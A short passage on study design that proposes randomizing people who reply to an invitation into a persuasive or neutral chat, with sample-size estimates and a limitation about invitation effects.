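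A cheaper design would invite everyone, then randomly assign half of those who reply to a persuasive chat and half to a neutral one. Detecting a 4-point effect takes about 320 people per arm, or about 6,400 invitations if one in ten people replies. The reply rate measures engagement, and comparing the two arms measures the effect on people who chose to talk without being paid. This design would miss any effect of the invitation itself, such as annoyance among people who ignored it. Measuring that would require an arm that receives no invitation.
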